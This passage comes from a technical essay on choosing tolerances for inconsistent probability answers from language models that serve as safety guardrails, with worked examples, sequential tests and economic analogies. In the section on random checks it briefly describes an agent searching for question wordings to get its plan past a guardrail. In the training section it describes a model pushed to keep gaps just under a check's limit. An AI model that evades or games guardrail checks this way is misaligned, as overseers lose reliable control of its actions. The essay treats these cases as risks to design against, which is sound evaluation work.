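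The measure has to be sensitive to conflicts that could change the decision. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions whose probability of harm is above 0.01. The model assigns a probability of 0.004 to harm and 0.99 to no harm, which implies a 0.01 probability of harm. The arbitrage profit is 0.003 and the market-maker metric is 0.0014, so the pair is well within the benchmark limit of 0.01. But the gap between 0.004 and 0.01 is 0.92 in log-odds, as large as the gap between 0.50 and 0.72.

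A log-odds measure needs a rule for answers close to 0 or 1, because the gap can otherwise be infinite. Potash replaced answers below 0.01 with 0.01 and answers above 0.99 with 0.99. This affected few conclusions in his study, where the correct answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9. In the guardrail example, the same rule would change 0.004 to 0.01 and remove the gap. An evaluator who cares about rare harms has to set the cutoff far below the guardrail's limit.

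A model can meet a tolerance on average and still exceed it in individual cases. In the stock-market study by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B had an average arbitrage profit of 0.002, but the profit was at least 0.005 on 15 of the 100 stock-days. The model would pass a limit of 0.005 on the average but fail it on those 15 stock-days. The average and the failure rate can also rank results differently. When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini on prediction-market questions, its average violation score on their rule for "or" was 0.11, and it failed 48% of the checks. On a rule linking "and" with "or", its average was lower, at 0.09, but it failed 65%.

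A single bad answer from a guardrail can cause harm, so the evaluator should limit individual gaps. But the largest gap in a sample tends to grow with the sample size, so a fixed limit on it becomes harder to meet as more checks are run. Limiting the share of checks that exceed the tolerance avoids this problem.

When a check fails, the system can query the model again, abstain or block the action. Querying again takes little compute, but if the system stops as soon as a check passes, it can accept conflicting answers by chance. If such answers have a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, at least one of five attempts will pass 67% of the time. The system should therefore average the answers from all attempts, including the failed ones.

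Abstaining can prevent errors, but it leaves some questions unanswered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested six language models on scientific reasoning and found that declining to answer when confidence was low substantially reduced the risk of error, while the models still answered a moderate share of the questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, so choosing when to answer mattered more than choosing the model. These models abstained because of low confidence, and nobody has shown that abstaining because of incoherence works equally well.

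Blocking an action is the natural response when doing nothing is safe, as it is when a plant is already shut down. In an emergency, every option may be risky, including doing nothing. The developer has to specify a fallback procedure for emergencies before the system goes into use, because a blocked action or a missing prediction would leave the operators without help.

### A floor from noise and a ceiling from the decision

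A useful tolerance must be large enough that ordinary variation from rewording a question seldom exceeds it, and small enough that a gap within it cannot change the decision.

To find the floor, suppose the evaluator measures the gap between a direct answer and the answer that related questions imply, using n wordings. If σ is the rewording noise in log-odds, the average gap has a standard error of σ/√n. For a model with no persistent incoherence, the average gap should rarely exceed twice this amount, so

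floor = 2σ/√n.

The ceiling is the distance in log-odds from the model's estimate to the guardrail's limit:

ceiling = log-odds of the limit − log-odds of the estimate.

In the guardrail example, the limit is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.004. Their log-odds are −4.60 and −5.52, so the ceiling on the tolerance is 0.92. If the related answers imply a probability more than 0.92 higher in log-odds than the estimate, that probability is above the limit. A gap in the other direction is also incoherent, but it would not lead the guardrail to allow something it would block based on the related answers.

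With noise of 0.3 and three wordings, the floor is 2 × 0.3/√3 = 0.35, so a tolerance between 0.35 and 0.92 would work. With noise of 0.6 and a single wording, the floor is 1.2, which is above the ceiling of 0.92. No tolerance would work in that case, because any tolerance low enough to protect the decision would reject many answers for random variation alone.

Where to put the tolerance within the range depends on how serious false alarms and misses are. A false alarm flags a case whose persistent gap is zero, and a miss passes one whose persistent gap reaches the ceiling. The table gives the rates of both errors for noise of 0.3 and three wordings, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and counting only gaps toward harm.

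| Tolerance | Cases with no persistent gap that fail | Cases with a persistent gap of 0.92 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 0.57 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 0.92 | almost none | 50% |

A tolerance equal to the ceiling misses half of the cases whose true gap is at the ceiling, because noise is as likely to lower the measured gap as to raise it. To keep both error rates near 2%, the tolerance has to be at least two standard errors above zero and at least two below the ceiling, which here means between 0.35 and 0.57.

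If dangerous gaps are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good test. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a persistent gap of 0.92 and the others have none. With a tolerance of 0.35, the evaluator can expect about 22 false alarms for every real one. That many false alarms is acceptable if each one leads only to a few more questions, but expensive if each one stops a factory.

When the floor for the tolerance is above the ceiling, using more wordings can bring it below. With noise of 0.6, two wordings lower the floor from 1.2 to 0.85, just below the ceiling, and seven are enough to keep both error rates near 2%. With one wording, the best compromise is a tolerance of 0.46, at which both error rates are 22%.

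The ceiling also falls as the model's estimate rises. If the model estimates the probability of harm at 0.0008, the ceiling is 2.5, and almost any model's floor is below it. At 0.008, the ceiling is only 0.23. With noise of 0.3, the evaluator would need eight wordings to bring the floor below that ceiling, and 29 to keep both error rates near 2%. A single tolerance for all answers is therefore either too loose for estimates near the limit or needlessly strict for those far from it.

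If the system already has both the direct and the implied probability, it can compare the higher one with the limit and needs no tolerance. A tolerance is useful when asking the related questions every time would be too slow or expensive. The evaluator then tests a sample of cases in advance and sets a safety margin for the guardrail. If gaps of 0.92 are rare enough in the sample, the guardrail can accept direct answers up to 0.004 and block or examine anything higher. This margin covers only conflicts between the model's answers, so it doesn't protect against consistent answers that are all too low.

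The weakest part of the calculation is the noise estimate. For events that were not rare, Potash found noise between 0.16 and 0.64 in log-odds, depending on the model. His three wordings were very similar, and real users will vary their questions more, which could raise the noise. A developer has to measure the noise again on the guardrail's own questions. The calculation also treats the wordings as independent. If several of them shift the answer in the same direction, averaging reduces the noise by less than the formula predicts.

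### A test based on sampling noise

Paleka and colleagues designed a test that allows for noise differently. They imagine a forecaster who runs an accurate simulation of the world n times and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. This forecaster's answers are coherent on average, but each question gets new simulations, so the answers are rarely exactly coherent. For an event with probability p, the answer's standard deviation is σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ = 1/√n.

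The test compares a model's inconsistency with what this imaginary forecaster would produce by chance. For a question with answer p and its negation with answer q, the score is

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are certain. A check fails if the score is above 2.58σ, because only 1% of the area under a bell curve lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from the middle. Paleka and colleagues use 400 simulations, which gives σ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.129. The answers 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while the rain answers 0.7 and 0.4 score 0.149 and fail.

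Each of the other rules has a similar score, so the permitted error depends on how noise combines in that rule. Suppose a model gives a storm a probability of 0.5, a flood given a storm 0.6, and both together 0.2. The last answer should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An error in either factor shrinks when multiplied by the other, so the tolerance here is only about 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the negation pair near 0.5. The actual difference is 0.1, so the model's answers fail the check.

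This gives different rules a common standard, but the noise level is an assumption. Paleka and colleagues chose σ so that the test would roughly match their limit of 0.01 on the market-maker metric, and they leave estimating a particular model's noise to future work. The choice makes a large difference. For answers near 0.5, the test allows a sum to differ from 1 by up to 0.09. If a model's sums vary randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 2% of its checks will fail. If the standard deviation is 0.16, 57% will fail, although neither model is persistently incoherent. These standard deviations correspond to the lowest and highest noise that Potash measured near 0.5, though he measured it on a different kind of gap.

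The test is also too lenient for rare harms. In 400 simulations, an event with a probability of 0.004 happens only 1.6 times on average, so chance alone could easily double or halve the estimate. The answers 0.004 and 0.99 therefore score only 0.049 and pass, even though the disagreement would matter to the guardrail.

A noise-based test shows whether an inconsistency is larger than chance would explain, but not whether it matters. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990), the economist Hal Varian makes this distinction about tests of whether firms maximize profits and consumers choose rationally. He argues that nobody optimizes exactly, so with enough data a statistical test will always reject exact optimization, even when behavior is nearly optimal. He recommends measuring how much money the mistakes cost instead.

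The same thing happens with coherence. With noise of 0.3 and 100 wordings, a gap of 0.07 in log-odds is statistically significant, but it cannot change a decision when the ceiling is 0.92. More data lowers the floor, which makes a tighter tolerance enforceable but does not justify one.

### Random and sequential checks

An evaluator cannot check every case, so must draw conclusions from a sample. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual method for certifying language-model systems. The evaluator draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, counts how often the system behaves as desired, and calculates an interval that contains the true rate with, for example, 95% confidence. To test coherence this way, the evaluator would draw groups of related questions and count how often the model's probabilities for a group stay within the tolerance.

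If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent checks all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once f is larger than about 3/n. Passing 300 random checks without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in 300 raises this upper limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 passes with no failures.

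Expecting no failures is more realistic at a higher tolerance. With the tolerance at the floor of 0.35 in the worked example, a model with no persistent incoherence would still fail about seven of 300 checks because of noise. At 0.57, the expected number of failures is 0.15, so the model would usually pass every check. A developer who wants to demonstrate a very low failure rate needs either a tolerance well above the floor or enough wordings to lower the floor.

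The checks also have to be independent. If an evaluator builds 300 checks from the same 20 answers, one answer can make many of them pass or fail. Andrews and Sarkar faced a similar problem because stocks may move together on the same date, so they treated each date as a unit when calculating their margins of error.

The 3/n rule does not cover questions an adversary chooses. If a model fails on 1% of 100,000 possible groups of questions, an adversary needs to find only one of the 1,000 failures. An agent trying to get its plan past a guardrail searches this way, as does a user who rewords a forbidden request until it succeeds. The sampling result still describes ordinary use, but only while users ask the kinds of questions the evaluator sampled.

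A deliberate search for failures can supply some of the missing evidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) studies the probability that a model produces a harmful output. Well-trained models do so very rarely, so plain sampling usually finds nothing and gives a lower limit of zero. The paper's method steers the model toward harmful text as it generates, which raises the lower limit while keeping it mathematically valid. For coherence, Dragonevskiy's learned trader could similarly search for the most profitable conflicts. Finding one would reveal a weakness in the model, but if the trader found none, a better search might still succeed.

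An evaluator monitoring a model in use will test it repeatedly, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. Repeating it after each of ten equal batches of data, using all the data so far, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

Reason and colleagues avoid this with a test that the evaluator can stop at any time. It checks whether a model's current prediction matches the average of its predictions after simulated new data. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, in each round, bets that the next update will shift the prediction in the same direction as the average earlier update. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the bettor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every round and reject coherence as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with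 at most a 5% risk of a false alarm overall.

The bettor does not bet while the average shift so far is below a fixed noise floor, so the test can miss incoherence smaller than that floor. It may also run out of rounds before there is enough evidence to reject. Reason and colleagues stress that failing to reject does not certify coherence. When they test several points at once, they average the bettors' wealth, which controls the false-alarm rate even though the same updates affect every point. Kato uses similar bets to make his calibration certificates valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

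Both tests start from an exact hypothesis, but an evaluator can use the same idea to monitor a tolerance. Suppose the evaluator accepts a failure rate of up to 1%. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 10.9 after each failed check and by 0.9 after each passed one. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates, the bettor tends to lose. One early failure raises the wealth to at most 10.9, which is below the alarm threshold of 20. Two failures within the first 18 checks raise it above 20, and the evaluator can then stop using the model. The risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

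### Two older conventions

For decades, other fields have accepted inconsistent judgments up to an agreed limit, usually a round number. In the 1970s, Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, a method for making decisions by comparing options in pairs. If someone judges A to be twice as important as B, and B twice as important as C, then A should be four times as important as C. Saaty enters the comparisons in a table and calculates the index (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, λ equals n and the index is zero. He divides the index by the average index of randomly filled tables and accepts a ratio of up to 0.10.

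The rule permits large disagreements. If the person says that A is nine times as important as C, instead of four, the ratio is still only about 0.06. Saaty later recommended stricter limits for small tables, including 0.05 for three options, which this example fails. Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick showed in 2008 that even when a table passes, the weights calculated from it can contradict the person's preferences. The person may prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, while the weights imply that the preference for C over D is stronger. This can happen because the limit is based on a comparison with random answers and has no connection to the decision.

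Varian's convention comes from the study of consumer choice. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for $100 when basket B would have cost $80, and on another day buys basket B for $100 when basket A would have cost $97. Each choice suggests that the shopper prefers the basket chosen, so the two choices conflict. The conflict disappears if we allow the shopper to waste 3% of the budget, so Sydney Afriat's efficiency index is 0.97.

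Economists often treat an index of 0.95 as good enough. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian writes that how small a violation has to be "depends on the problem at hand", then suggests that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, is probably reasonable. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) chooses 95% "perhaps for sentimental reasons". He applied this threshold to 38 hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on goods whose prices changed from week to week. Nine patients made conflicting choices, but only four had an index below 0.95, and only one was below 0.90. His conclusion that the patients were close to rational therefore hardly depends on the exact threshold.

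Later economists have criticized the index as well as the limit. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) notes that researchers use it widely although its motivation is "not always well understood". Andrews points out that it can equal 1 even when choices conflict, if one of the baskets costs exactly as much as the shopper spent. He mentions alternatives that measure how much money someone could extract from the conflict. These are zero only when the choices don't conflict, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that, for well-behaved preferences, no index can both vary continuously and give a perfect score exactly when the choices are consistent.

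This objection to the efficiency index doesn't apply to a tolerance for coherence, because the arbitrage profit is zero exactly when unconditional answers are coherent, and it changes by at most the largest change in any answer. Choosing a number for the tolerance is still a problem.

A high score can also be meaningless if the test is easy. Andrews cites a study in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments, but the choices involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. More goods and more varied budgets might have exposed more conflicts. Saaty's ratio is useful here because it accounts for the test's difficulty by dividing by the result for random answers. Varian's approach has the advantage of measuring inconsistency by what it costs.

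The two conventions give different tolerances for a question and its negation. Two answers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average arbitrage profit of 1/6, so a tolerance of a tenth of the random score would be about 0.017, which allows sums up to 1.03. A tolerance of a 5% loss per ticket would allow sums up to 1.10, the same as in the election example behind Paleka and colleagues' limit. The guardrail's conflicting answers of 0.004 and 0.99 have a profit of 0.003, which would fall within all three limits. A familiar round number makes results easy to compare across studies, but it cannot justify relying on a model for a particular decision.

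### Zero in training and a positive limit in use

A developer can accept some incoherence in a finished model while still training it to be fully coherent. A machinist likewise aims for the exact diameter and accepts parts that miss it by less than the tolerance. Aiming for the edge of the permitted range would produce many rejects and leave the accepted parts with little margin.

Andrews argues for aiming at zero violations, because this ensures that the answers fit some probability distribution without the developer having to choose which one. The training objective that Bengio and colleagues require also aims for zero. Dragonevskiy argues that a coherence penalty need not conflict with accuracy at the best solution, because moving to the nearest coherent answers reduces the total squared error whichever outcomes occur.

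This argument concerns the best solution, not the path to it, and half of Dragonevskiy's first runs with the penalty collapsed into uninformative answers. The argument also depends on the measure. On a mathematical question, where logic settles the answer, the arbitrage profit against a single answer equals its absolute error. Suppose a model has good but inconclusive grounds for giving a number a 60% chance of being prime. If it answers p, its expected profit penalty is

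0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p,

which is lowest at p = 1. Training on this penalty alone would push the model from a sensible 0.6 to unjustified certainty. Squared distance does not have this effect, since its expected value is lowest at 0.6. A developer who demands zero should therefore use a proper penalty on such questions, or apply the arbitrage penalty only to relations the model can work out.

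A tolerance built into the training loss has a different defect. If the penalty starts only when a gap exceeds 0.5 in log-odds, reducing a gap from 0.49 to 0.1 does not lower the loss. Other parts of the training, such as a reward for approving what users ask for, could then push gaps up to the limit. Without noise, a model whose direct answers were always 0.49 below the implied ones would pass every individual check. For rare harms, however, the implied total would be about 1.6 times the model's direct total.

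To catch this, the evaluator can also limit the average signed gap, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. With noise of 0.3 and three wordings, each case has a standard error of 0.17, but the average over 100 independent cases has a standard error of 0.017 if noise is the only source of variation. A common shift of 0.49 would be easy to detect, and even a shift of 0.05 would be noticeable. A real model's gaps also vary from item to item, which widens the margin of error, but the limit on the average can still be much tighter than the limit on a single case.

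A model trained on a consistency measure can learn to satisfy it without forecasting better. Choosing among versions of a model based on their test results can have a similar effect, even if developers never train on the measure. Suppose a version with unacceptable incoherence has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tests 20 such versions independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and can be released. The evaluator should therefore keep the final questions secret, record every version tested, and use new questions after each failure.

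Testing on new questions prevents a developer from fitting the model to particular items, but the developer can still fit it to the kind of test, for example by making its answers nearly certain. If a new version has a lower incoherence score but worse calibration, the developer should treat the lower score as a warning and should not narrow the safety margin because of it.
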